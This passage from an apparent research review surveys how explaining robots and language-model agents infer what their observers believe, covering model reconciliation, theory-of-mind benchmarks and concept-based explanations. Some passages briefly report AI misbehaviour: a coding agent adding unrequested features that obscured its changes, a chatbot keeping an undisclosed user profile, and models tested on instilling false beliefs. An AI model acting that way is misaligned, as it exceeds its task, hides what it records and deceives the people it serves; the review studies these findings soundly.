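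Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, apply the same measure to actions. Their second agent has learned by trial and error to walk through tunnels, preferably on cells of a certain colour. For each action $a$ in a state $s$, it has an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the reward that the action will bring in the long run. To make its preference clear to an observer, the agent adds a bonus for actions that reveal which policy it is following:

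$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s, a) = Q(s, a) + \alpha \log P_h(\pi_R \mid s, a)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the agent's policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Dragan's formula needs a destination, whereas this one works for any policy, such as staying on red cells. The agent becomes more legible by avoiding colours that other policies would favour. With $\alpha = 1$, its legibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.48, while its success rate, the share of tunnels it completed without hitting an obstacle, fell only from 0.99 to 0.95. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 increased the legibility score to just 0.51 and cut the success rate to 0.87. Most of the gain in legibility therefore came with only a small drop in the success rate, at least for the simulated observer that computed the scores, as no people took part in this test.

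Both agents start from probabilities that the researchers chose. They update their estimate of the observer after everything they say or do, but they can't update it from what the observer says to them.

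## Reading the observer's beliefs from conversation with a language model

People who ask a robot a question reveal some of what they believe about the robot. "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" makes sense only if the person asking thinks there is such a cup, the robot has noticed it, and the robot knows how to grasp cups. If one of these beliefs doesn't match the robot's model, that mismatch is probably why the person is puzzled. A robot that can find the mismatch may not need a formal model of the observer.

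Besch and colleagues based their wheelchair-mounted robot arm on this idea. They use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The model compares the user's question with the robot's records and looks for assumptions by the user that the records don't support.

### From a question to a divergence

The robot's object database lists the kinds of object it knows, its world model lists the individual objects it has currently located, and its action model contains the preconditions and effects of its actions. From these, the robot works out which actions are available at the moment and which are blocked, and it stores the missing preconditions of each blocked action.

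Besch and colleagues sort divergences by whether they concern objects or actions, and by whether they concern the robot's general knowledge or the current scene. This gives four types, to which they add a "false divergence" for questions about something the robot can in fact do:

| What the user takes for granted | What the robot's records contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The robot knows this kind of object | No such kind in the object database | Grasping a toy pineapple |
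| The robot has located this object | A known kind, but none in the world model | Grasping a purple mug |
| The robot knows how to do this | An action that is neither available nor blocked | Cutting an apple |
| The robot can do this now | A blocked action | Pouring from a thermos it isn't holding |
| The robot can't do this now | An available action (false divergence) | Grasping an apple within reach |

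The name of the last type is a little misleading, because the user does have a belief that contradicts the robot's model. They believe the robot can't do what they asked about.

The robot searches its records in a fixed order:

1. It looks for the object in the object database. If nothing similar is there, it says that it doesn't know the object.
2. It looks for the action among those available. If it finds the action, it says that it can do this after all.
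3. It looks for the object in the world model. If the object isn't there, it says that it hasn't located it.
4. It looks for the action among those blocked. If it finds the action, it names the missing precondition. Otherwise it says that nobody has trained it to do this.

For the greenish cup, the language model matches the user's words to the database entry "green_mug" in the first step. A program that only compared spellings would miss this connection. The mismatch appears in the third step, because the robot hasn't located a green mug.

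Because the search stops at the first mismatch, the user may hear about only one of several problems. Suppose the robot can't cut and also hasn't located an apple. A user who asks why it can't cut an apple will hear that the apple is missing, and may put one on the table before finding out that the robot can't cut. The fourth step also treats a missing entry as proof of a missing skill, although the language model may have failed to match the user's word for the action.

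### When the user corrects the robot

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If they insist that the mug is there, a second model, which takes images as well as text, looks for it in the robot's camera image. If this model finds the mug, it suggests moving the wheelchair to get a better view, so that the robot's usual perception system can detect it. If the model doesn't find the mug, or if moving doesn't help, the robot adds the mug to its world model anyway and asks the user to show where it is by steering the arm towards it.

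Preconditions are easier to correct. If the robot believes the microwave is closed and the user replies "But the microwave is open!", the language model translates the reply into the planning language and overwrites the old fact. Users can't fill gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way, because teaching it a new object or skill usually takes an expert.

Ordinary model reconciliation assumes the agent's model is right, whereas this procedure ends by assuming the user is right. That is reasonable when the user is sitting next to the objects, since cameras often miss what people can easily see. But the robot doesn't check the claim about the microwave, so if the user has misjudged it, the robot adopts the mistake.

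### How well the robot explained itself

Besch and her co-authors first tried the system on the real robot, asking the questions themselves, and the system answered all of them correctly. For a larger test, they put together 40 episodes, each with a photograph, a matching world model and a user's question, and ran each three times on a simulated copy of the robot.

| Task | Episodes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
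| Explaining that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining which precondition is missing | 11 | 79% |
| Suggesting how to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

A model that received the photographs and questions but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks. The right answers therefore depended on what the robot believed, not only on common sense about kitchens.

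Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd names in the robot's records. The kitchen cabinet, for example, was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such names, accuracy rose to 92%. They had found the problem by inspecting failures in the same 11 episodes, so the improvement confirms the cause of the mistakes but doesn't show how the system would do on new episodes. It also shows that the system still partly assumes a shared vocabulary, since the robot's symbols have to resemble ordinary English even though the user no longer has to know them.

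The scores average two sets of labels, one by an author and one by the same language model that produced the answers. The two sets agreed closely. The 40 episodes didn't cover unknown objects, actions the robot had never learned or false divergences, which appeared only in the trial on the real robot. Besch and colleagues left a user study to future work, so it is unknown whether the explanations help the people who would need them.

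### What a question leaves out

The method works well with "Why can't you?" questions because they name an action and usually an object. But a user might instead ask the kitchen robot, "Why are you going to the pantry?" This user may think there is a cold drink in the refrigerator, or may know there isn't but not know that the robot can cool a warm drink with ice. The question is the same in both cases, but the user needs a different answer in each. Besch's group has not yet covered questions about why a plan is the best one, which are the main concern of model reconciliation.

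A similar problem arises with coding agents, language-model programs that edit and run software for a developer. According to *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a developer's request alone doesn't show what the developer understands, so the study combines requests with records of what developers did and what they could explain afterwards. In its sample, the kinds of developer who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves.

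Someone with a false belief may also see no reason to ask. In *MindHelper* (2026), a robot watches people and infers their false beliefs about where things are, but steps in only when one gets in the way of the person's task. For instance, when David looks for an apple in the wrong place, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. This spares people needless corrections, but a false belief about the robot itself may not block anyone's task. The user who sees the robot walk past the refrigerator can still get a drink while believing that the robot is broken.

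### Reconciliation in both directions

Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, start from the idea that neither side has the whole picture. The human and the robot each have a set of facts about a shared task and form expectations about what the other will do. The aim is to exchange facts until these expectations are close to what each of them actually does, which means minimising

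$$d(\pi^{H(R)}, \pi^R) + d(\pi^{R(H)}, \pi^H)$$

Here $\pi^R$ is the robot's policy and $\pi^{H(R)}$ is the policy the human expects it to follow. Likewise, $\pi^H$ is the human's policy and $\pi^{R(H)}$ is the policy the robot expects the human to follow. The function $d$ measures how far apart two policies are. Earlier work on model reconciliation dealt only with the first term. The second covers cases in which the human surprises the robot.

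The human can start the exchange by interrupting, or the robot can start it when it notices that the human isn't doing what it expected, by describing the difference and asking about it. A language model then identifies from the human's words whose facts are incomplete and what to add. If the robot is missing something, another language model updates its planning model. If the human is missing something, the robot tells them. The human then repeats what the robot has told them, so the robot can check whether they understood.

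Moorman and colleagues describe an experiment, which they had not yet run, in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party together. Each would start with true but incomplete facts, so combining what they know would always be right. The experiment would therefore leave out the harder case in which the person and the robot contradict each other and one of them is wrong.

### Estimating a person's model from an argument

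A longer conversation gives the agent more to go on than a single question. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, estimate what a person believes from the arguments the person accepts and makes. Their method, Persona, considers every combination of true and false statements that the person might believe. At first they are all equally likely. When one side presents an argument $A$, the agent updates the probability of each combination $m$:

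$$P_{\text{new}}(m) = \begin{cases} p(A)\, \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{\sum_{m' \models A} P_{\text{old}}(m')} & \text{if } m \models A \\[2ex] (1 - p(A))\, \dfrac{P_{\text{old}}(m)}{\sum_{m' \not\models A} P_{\text{old}}(m')} & \text{if } m \not\models A \end{cases}$$

Here $m \models A$ means that all the premises of the argument are true in $m$, and $p(A)$ is how likely the person thinks this is. After the update, the combinations in which the argument holds have a total probability of $p(A)$, and the others have a total of $1 - p(A)$.

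The example in the paper uses abstract letters, but it could equally be about the kitchen robot. The robot argues that the refrigerator is empty and that, if it is, a trip to the pantry is worthwhile. The user finds this 67% likely, and replies that there is no ice, and that without ice the trip isn't worthwhile. The user is 90% sure of that. With three statements there are eight combinations, and the robot's estimate changes as follows:

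| Probability that the user believes | At first | After the robot's argument | After the user's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 50% | 78% | 53% |
| There is ice | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| The trip is worthwhile | 50% | 78% | 9% |

The robot can now infer that it should mention the ice. But its estimate that the user believes the refrigerator is empty has also fallen, although the user said nothing about the refrigerator. Someone who thinks the trip isn't worthwhile must reject either the claim that the refrigerator is empty or the inference that the robot should therefore go to the pantry, and the formula treats the two as about equally likely. A human listener would probably assume that the user had accepted the first claim and was now raising a separate objection.

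Persona also adjusts for how people express confidence. Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so it converts a stated confidence into a probability using two numbers that it fits to each person. With one setting of those numbers, a stated confidence of 0.6 becomes the 67% in the example.

The researchers tested Persona on data from 184 participants, who discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue by how much they agreed with each. Persona then predicted the ranking. Its predictions for the fourth round were significantly better when it had learned from three earlier rounds than from one or two. It did better than two older methods in every round,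 but its advantage over using the same settings for everyone was no longer significant by the fifth (p = 0.64). In estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments, it was not significantly better than the plain update without any adjustment for confidence (p = 0.57).

The study shows that a few exchanges can reveal a useful amount about someone's beliefs, at least when they choose from prepared arguments and state their confidence each time. People do neither in ordinary conversation, and the method also needs both sides to use the same logical statements. Tang and colleagues leave the translation from natural language into these statements to future work.

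### Can language models keep track of what people believe?

A language model could infer the observer's beliefs from conversation if it doesn't confuse what is true with what a person believes. Researchers usually test this with stories like the Sally-Anne test, in which a character doesn't see a change. Models often make mistakes because they have access to the whole story, while the character saw only part of it.

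*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) guards against this by making the model work through the story one event at a time. At each step, the model records the true state of the world, what each person could observe, what they now believe and what they would do given their goal. A person's beliefs change only if they saw the event or heard about it. The model then checks each possible answer against this record instead of answering directly from the story.

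Across five benchmarks, UserHarness answered up to 95.94% of the questions correctly on average. Models that read the story and answered directly averaged between 46% and 78%. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 51% to 92% with UserHarness. Most remaining errors involved deeply nested beliefs, predictions of future actions and social goals.

The language model's contribution to this is less clear. A version that used only hand-written rules averaged 75.6%. It answered every question correctly on the ToMi benchmark but only 7% on BigToM. The researchers had refined the rules by looking at the test questions, though not the answers. They conclude that some of these benchmarks may overestimate models' theory of mind. When they let the language models override the record, accuracy fell because the models often rejected correct reasoning.

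Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how models do this internally, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. These components respond to outdated photographs as well as false beliefs, so models seem to solve such tasks partly through a general ability to detect outdated information. They leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to beliefs. A general mechanism might still be useful for explanation, since a user's mistaken belief that the refrigerator is stocked can be out of date in the same way as yesterday's photograph.

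Answering questions about beliefs is also different from influencing them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to make simulated characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending characters into rooms. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of producing a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of correctly answering questions about false beliefs. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the question tasks would pass only about a third of the tasks that required action. GPT-5 showed no significant difference between the two and was the only model to outperform the human participants. All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which is encouraging because explanations aim to produce true beliefs.

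In that study the models knew what the characters had seen. An explaining agent often has to find out through conversation what its observer has seen. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tested persuasion when the other party's beliefs and preferences were hidden. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 29% after eight, while the models did no better with eight messages than with one. Those models included o1-preview, from 2024. The newer results from Slater and colleagues suggest that the gap has narrowed for planning, but that work didn't test whether models now learn more from a conversation.

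Better scores on story-based theory-of-mind tests may not make a model a better conversation partner. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and applied four techniques that raise benchmark scores. None significantly improved the models' performance in mathematics, coding or document editing with simulated users. Some raised automatic ratings of the models' empathy in counselling conversations, but 100 people who talked to the different versions showed no significant preference. This evidence bears only indirectly on explanation, because none of the tasks required a model to explain its own behaviour. But helping someone with a coding problem does depend on a relevant skill, working out what they know and what they are trying to do.

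### Fitting the explanation to what the user already knows

*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing explanation itself. Its robot shortens explanations of its own behaviour when the user already knows part of them. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user should have learned from it, such as "The robot can be obstructed by obstacles", and stores each item with the date. When the user asks another question, the robot writes a full explanation and looks for stored items with a similar meaning. If it finds any, the language model shortens the text.

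The robot also accounts for forgetting. It assumes the user still remembers an item after a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast the memory fades. If the user has a 90% chance of remembering something after a week, the chance after 30 days is about 64%. The lower the chance, the more detail the robot keeps. Wang's robot, by contrast, treats an action as expected forever once it has explained it.

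The researchers simulated conversations with a hospital robot and a kitchen robot. In the version they considered best, the explanations were shorter than those for a user with no history by the following amounts:

| Time since the first conversation | Topic explained before | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 39% | 3% |
| One month | 26% | 4% |

Another version gave the language model the user's whole record and wrote the short explanation in a single step. After a week, it shortened explanations of new topics by 65%, almost as much as those of familiar ones. A record of what the user knows can therefore do harm if the agent can't tell which parts are relevant. Even the best version missed about half of the relevant items.

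No users took part, and the main result is the length of the explanations. The robot also assumes that people learn whatever it tells them, so if someone misunderstood the first explanation, the second will leave out what they still need to know.

Explanations of this kind could help developers who rely on coding agents. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that such agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding of the code. In one case the agent added features that the task didn't require, which made the code harder to follow. The study calls for summaries that faithfully explain all the changes an agent makes.

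Existing user models for programming tools have other purposes. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a second agent that keeps notes on each developer's goals, habits and preferences. On a benchmark with simulated developers, this raised the share of solved tasks from 18.1% to 59.7%. In a three-week study, 17 professional developers accepted the second agent's suggestions, fully or in part, 86% of the time. The notes help the agent interpret vague requests. They model the developer's own aims ($\widetilde{M}_r^H$ in the planning notation) rather than what the developer thinks the agent has done.

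*TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta et al., 2026) presents an assistant that adapts explanations to the user's knowledge, but it explains existing code, not its own actions. It gets its information from a questionnaire about the developer's expertise, role and preferred style. In a test with 18 people, those using it took 224 seconds on average to understand a piece of code, compared with 304 seconds without any AI help. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and answers were about equally accurate with and without the assistant. Nobody used a version without the questionnaire, so the study can't show whether adapting the explanations made any difference.

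### Can anyone inspect an implicit user model?

A planning agent's estimate of its observer is a list of features. If the agent's explanation doesn't mention that the refrigerator is empty, a designer can check whether the list recorded this as something the user already knew. A language model that infers the user's beliefs as it writes its answer may have no such list. Any estimate it makes consists of patterns of activity inside the network, so a wrong guess is hard to find and correct.

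The objection applies only partly to Besch's robot. The robot has no full model of the user that anyone could inspect, but each explanation corresponds to a particular step of the search. If the robot says that it hasn't found the mug, the user and the designer both know which divergence it has inferred.

Designers can also have the language model write down its estimate of the observer's beliefs, as Gebellí and colleagues do with a list of known facts and Qian and colleagues do with a record of each person's beliefs. People can inspect this estimate only if they can see it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot called Day for a month before the researchers showed them the psychological profile it had kept of them. A written estimate may also be unfaithful, meaning that it differs from what shaped the model's answer.

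Users who can see an estimate of their beliefs may be able to correct it. SAMI, an agent that introduces Georgia Tech students to others with similar interests, has served more than 11,000 people, many of whom have asked it to revise what it recorded about them. Kim, Islam and Goel describe how it can do this in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. In their example, a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, and SAMI records Seoul as their location. When the student objects, SAMI traces the mistake to the step in which it extracted facts from the post, changes the entry and explains these steps to the student. The same procedure could work for beliefs about an agent, although people may find it harder to notice a mistake in a list of their own beliefs than in their location.

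Other researchers try to read the estimate directly from the network. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a language model's internal activity how it would answer if asked about the user's education, gender and other attributes. On natural conversations, the classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on prompts in which users state such facts outright scored almost 1 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A method that seems to work when users state facts about themselves may therefore fail when they reveal them indirectly, as people usually do.

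Such readings can also be shown to users. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 dashboard that let people see and change a chatbot's assumptions about their age, gender, education and social status. It helped them expose biased behaviour and gave them a greater sense of control. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a more ambitious tool, Latent Mirror, which would let users ask a model what it assumes about them and trace each assumption to the conversations behind it.

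So far this work concerns what kind of person the user is. An explaining agent needs an estimate of the user's beliefs about the agent, which are harder to reduce to a few categories and can change with every sentence. Holmov's classifiers also learn to predict the model's own answers about the user, so they show the model's estimate, which may be wrong. The agent still has to check that estimate with the user, for example by asking them to repeat the explanation in their own words.

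## Whether the observer lacks facts, concepts or reasoning power

An observer can restate an explanation in their own words and still find the robot's behaviour strange. They may have learned a missing fact without seeing how it relates to the plan, or the explanation may use terms that mean little to them. The information an explanation must supply therefore depends on how the observer's model differs from the agent's, and researchers disagree about how the two differ.

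Sakai and Nagai describe a plan as the product of three things:

$$\mathbb{A} : \Pi \times \tau \to \pi$$

$\Pi$ is a world model, which contains the possible states, the available actions, where each action leads and what it costs. $\tau$ is a constraint, such as the requirement that the plan be optimal or easy to explain. The planning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ uses both to produce the plan $\pi$. The formula has no separate symbol for the goal, but planning models keep it with the state, actions and costs, so it fits best in the world model. A user who differs from the robot in any of the three may expect a different plan:

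| What differs | What the user assumes | What is true of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| State | The hallway is clear | A box is blocking the hallway |
| Actions | The robot can climb the step to the terrace | It can't climb steps |
| Costs | Carpet is as easy to cross as tiles | Carpet drains its battery twice as fast |
| Goal | The robot is bringing the user a drink | It is setting the table for guests |
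| Constraint | The robot takes the shortest route | It takes the route people expect |
| Planning algorithm | The robot thinks one step ahead, like the user | It plans the whole task before starting |

A single sentence can correct any of the first five assumptions. The last row is different, because telling users that the robot plans further ahead doesn't enable them to plan that far themselves. The divergences that Besch's robot looks for all concern objects and actions, so they belong in the first two rows.

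Sakai and Nagai concentrate on the world model and treat the user's algorithm and constraint as known. They consider estimating everything at once very difficult, because the number of possibilities a person considers and what that person can observe depend on each other.

### Observers who think in less detail

Sakai and Nagai point out that a toddler whose parents always open the front door may not realise it needs a key. The toddler's idea of opening a door doesn't include locks, which is different from having a false belief about the lock. Helpful instructions therefore have to mention the key, the keyhole and which way to turn. Adults who watch a complicated machine can lack concepts in the same way.

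*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) has the robot prepare for observers whose models differ in detail. The robot starts from its own model and leaves out facts one at a time. The resulting models form a lattice, a network in which each link adds or removes one fact. The robot's full model is at the bottom and the most naive model is at the top. The robot assumes the observer's model is somewhere in the lattice but doesn't know where.

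In their example, a Mars rover needs a battery level above 75% to take a rock sample, so it drives to its lander to recharge first. An operator on Earth asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The direct route is the foil, and the rover uses it to locate the operator's model in the lattice. Someone who knew about the 75% requirement probably wouldn't suggest the direct route, so the rover can rule out every model in which that route fails.

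The rover considers only the most naive of the remaining models. A fact that rules out the foil for someone who knows very little also rules it out for someone who knows more, because further details can only rule out more plans. The rover therefore explains the 75% requirement and how to tell when the battery has reached that level. It doesn't need to mention its lower battery thresholds or its storage space.

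If the observer raises several foils, the rover may have to explain several facts. The cost of explaining a fact $p$, written $C_p$, is the number of changes it makes to the observer's model. A quick version of the search repeatedly picks the fact with the lowest cost per foil defeated:

$$\frac{C_p}{|F' \cap R(p)|}$$

Here $F'$ is the set of foils not yet defeated, and $R(p)$ is the set that the fact defeats. Suppose one fact requires six changes and defeats three foils. A second fact requires two changes and defeats two of those foils, and a third requires one change and defeats the remaining one. The first fact requires two changes per foil and the others require one, so the program picks the second and third facts, and the observer has to take in three changes instead of six.

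Sreedharan and his co-authors tested the method on five standard planning domains. A single foil always required just one fact. In the rover problems, explaining that fact took 3.6 changes on average, compared with about 169 for everything the lattice could leave out. But an explanation can be long even when the foil narrows it to one fact. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, one fact took 51 changes out of 221.

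The wording of a foil also indicates how much detail the person can use. In a demonstration, a robot puts away groceries but leaves a jar of sugar for a human to put on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't finish the job and is told that it can't reach. An expert suggests a particular grip and learns that holding the jar that low would make the arm hit the table.

Miller points out that most earlier programs that answered contrastive questions gave two complete explanations, one for what happened and one for the foil, instead of using the foil to narrow the explanation.

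The lattice covers observers whose knowledge is incomplete, but none of its levels fits an observer with false beliefs, such as an operator who believes that the rover recharges while driving. Conformant explanations can deal with false beliefs but, unlike the lattice method, they assume that the observer plans perfectly.

### Concepts that the agent lacks

Every model in the lattice uses the robot's own concepts. But many systems learn to act from images or other raw data and may have no internal symbol for something like "the refrigerator is empty". Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that what such systems learn may not translate directly into human vocabulary.

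One solution is to let users supply the vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), people list the concepts they think matter for a task. The system trains a classifier for each concept to decide whether that concept applies in a given state, then uses the concepts to build just enough of a planning model to answer a question.

The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player has to jump over a skull to reach a key. Suppose a user asks why the player doesn't just walk left, straight through the skull. The system can tell that this move fails, but it has to find a reason in the user's terms:

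1. It lists the concepts that don't apply at the point of failure, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left".
2. It samples nearby states in which moving left works.
3. It crosses off every concept that is missing from one of those states. The player can move left without a ladder or a key, so neither is necessary.
4. It gives the remaining concept as the reason, which here is that there must be no skull on the left.

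If the user instead suggests attacking the skull, the move works but costs far more than the system's entire plan, which costs 20. The system finds the lowest cost of an attack among sampled states with a skull on the left, and reports that attacking in such states costs at least 500.

When the system rules out every concept in the user's vocabulary, it signals that a concept is missing, because the existing ones can't express the reason. Model reconciliation has no equivalent signal.

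An explanation that uses only the user's concepts may confirm whatever the user already suspected. The system therefore calculates the probability that a concept is really a precondition, and can withhold the explanation if that probability is too low. It found the right concept in every test, but in one case gave it a probability of only 0.51, because the concept applied in so many states that finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence.

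In one of the user studies, graduate students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. Whenever they tried an impossible move, 23 learned which condition was missing, while 25 saw an image that highlighted the parts of the screen an AI player would focus on. The first group took 44 seconds on average to finish and the second took 134 (p = 0.021). The highlighted area always included the switch, but people still had to work out what about it mattered.

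This is good evidence that naming a condition works better than pointing at a region. It is weaker evidence that people need explanations in their own concepts, because the vocabulary came from other students. Those students also differed a good deal in what they noticed, and six of them produced 25 different concepts for one version of the game.

The approach also assumes that a few high-level concepts can capture when actions work and what they cost. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) cautions that this may not hold in more complex environments. *State2Explanation* (2023) requires a useful concept to show how an action helps or hinders the agent's goal, and to apply in more than one situation. "Higher Q-value", meaning a higher estimate of future reward, doesn't qualify, even if it accurately describes what the agent maximises.

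A system that has noticed a missing concept still has to decide what to do about it. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) introduces the term "vocabulary reconciliation", which covers adding concepts to the system, teaching concepts to the person, and correcting cases in which the two use a word differently. It warns that a system may force what a person says into its existing concepts instead of recognising that it needs a new one.

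Teaching a system a new concept usually takes many labelled examples, but these can be easier to find if the user names a consequence of the concept. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) uses this idea to learn people's preferences. Suppose a user wants a robot to avoid "wobbly" stacks of dishes. The robot lacks the concept "wobbly" but can detect dishes on the floor, and the user tells it that wobbly stacks lead to dishes on the floor. When a dish ends up there, the robot asks whether the stack was wobbly just before, so it asks about likely examples instead of random stacks. A robot that explains itself could use the same method to learn words for its answers.

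Even trained operators may think in terms that a planner lacks. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) examines autonomous underwater vehicles, whose operators and planners typically represent a mission differently. An operator might think about finishing one area before starting the next, while the plan lists only separate positions and actions. The researchers automatically extended the planner's model with certain concepts of space and time. In a qualitative study, the new concepts could be used in both the operators' questions and the vehicle's answers, helped people express what they wanted from the mission, and made the explanations more relevant. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often missing concepts cause an operator's confusion.

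### Having the facts and missing the consequence

An observer can also share all the agent's facts and concepts and still be puzzled. Suppose the kitchen robot has to take out the rubbish and come back. The front door locks behind it, so it fetches the key first. The user knows that the door locks itself and that the robot needs the key to get back in, but is thinking only about getting the bag to the bin, so fetching the key looks like a detour.

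The user's model contains no mistakes, and the robot's plan is the best one in that model, so model reconciliation would produce no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human can compute the optimal plan for any problem, but this user hasn't computed it for this one.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) offers a way to represent people who plan only a few steps ahead. They search for a plan until they have used up a budget $\eta$, then carry out the most promising partial plan they have found. They plan again when they reach the end of it or something unexpected happens. The budget varies randomly each time:

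$$\eta \sim \text{Negative-Binomial}(r, q)$$

The numbers $r$ and $q$ determine how large the budget usually is and how much it varies. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) uses this model to study how observers interpret others' mistakes, such as forgetting the keys and getting locked out.

In both works, the person being watched is the one with the limited reasoning budget. An explaining robot would have to apply the model to the observer instead. It could then mention the first important consequence beyond the observer's budget, such as that the robot would be locked out without the key. This would give the observer a conclusion they hadn't drawn from facts they already knew about the door. But the robot would also have to estimate the observer's budget, which probably changes with how tired or busy they are.

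Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, avoid this estimate by letting people test their own ideas. If the user asks why the robot fetches the key, the program adds the constraint that the robot must not fetch it, plans again and shows the new plan next to the original. In this example there may be no new plan, or only one in which the robot waits outside until someone opens the door. The user only has to compare the results, because the planner has done the reasoning.

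The user can add more constraints and try again. This requires no model of the observer, but the user and the planner need the same names for actions and objects. The user may also end up convinced that their own plan is better. Krarup and colleagues accept this because they see the exchange as a negotiation over the plan.

They also showed fifteen participants videos of plans in three domains whose planning models were well known, and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". In about 90% of all the questions, participants contrasted something in the plan with an alternative, and in 75 they asked why a certain action was in the plan at all. If the participants knew the models well, missing facts can't explain most of these questions. However, the researchers sorted the questions by form and not by what had caused the confusion, so some participants may still have overlooked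 a fact.

Krarup's group also describes how people's questions changed after a planner took over control of drilling. At first, users mostly asked about the model as a whole, to check that it was correct. Once they understood and trusted it, they were more likely to ask about the purpose of particular actions and the alternatives. This suggests that gaps in knowledge matter most at first and gaps in reasoning matter more later, but the evidence is a description of one project, not a measurement.

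Some inferences are hard to follow because the robot has learned them from data. *Explainable knowledge graph embedding* (Daruna, Das and Chernova, 2022) uses the term "inference reconciliation" for explaining how such learned knowledge affects a robot's decisions. The robot in the paper relies on a learned representation of facts and relations that people can't read directly. The system uses a decision tree to approximate individual inferences, then turns the result into sentences for non-experts.

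*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) draws a related distinction among people who make decisions with the help of an AI prediction. Some are misinformed, while others have accurate information but still choose poorly, perhaps because they lack time. A third group has no information of their own to judge the prediction or the explanation by. These people can't benefit from a list of reasons and need something like the probability that the prediction is correct.

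### The minds that people read into machines

Observers who don't know how a machine works often rely on what they know about people. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. One group saw a picture of a one-armed machine, another a small humanoid, and the third a robot that looks almost exactly like a woman. Each person explained ten everyday actions, which produced 1,800 explanations.

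In all three groups, most of the explanations implied that the robot had mental capacities, and the share was higher when the robot looked more human. People mainly attributed perception, desires and thinking to it. They rarely mentioned feelings or choices.

The classification was broad, however. "The fridge was empty" counted as evidence of a mind because the robot would have had to perceive this, and "To keep the plant healthy" counted because it implies a desire. People could give either answer without believing that the robot has experiences. The comparison between the robots is more informative because the same classification was used for all of them. A human-like face seems to make people expect more human abilities, so they may assume that the robot saw where they put a mug when it was facing them but its camera was not.

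People also refer to mental states when they explain what cars do. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), 54 people explained the behaviour of a car in short animated scenes. They referred to the car's mental states just as often when told it was self-driving as when told only that it was a car. Another 382 people rated the explanations, and preferred explanations of the car's purpose to explanations of how the scene would have to change for the car to act differently. The best predictor of an explanation's rating was how much it seemed to refer to goals.

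The question about purpose, why the car "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal", was itself contrastive, so this result is not clear evidence against contrastive explanation. One of the less popular explanations, for instance, was that the car would not have stopped if there had been no pedestrians. That gives the cause of the stop but not its purpose. The ratings also measure what people like, and people can like an explanation in terms of purpose even if it is false.

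Inferring a purpose from behaviour is risky even when the agent has one. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, discusses a method that measures an agent's intention by how likely it is to fulfil a certain desire. This measure mixes what the agent is trying to do with how easy it is to do. Montese therefore compares the measured probability with the highest one the agent could achieve. A car that lets pedestrians cross 60% of the time is doing all it can if 60% is its maximum, but it must have other priorities if it could reach 95%. Montese also questions whether explanations in terms of purpose are reliable for agents that contain language models, because these models learn to predict the next piece of text.

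Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people may also make the opposite mistake, taking an explaining agent for a simple tool when it is modelling them. Such a user might answer the agent's questions carelessly, without realising that the answers will shape later explanations.

### When the observer is right

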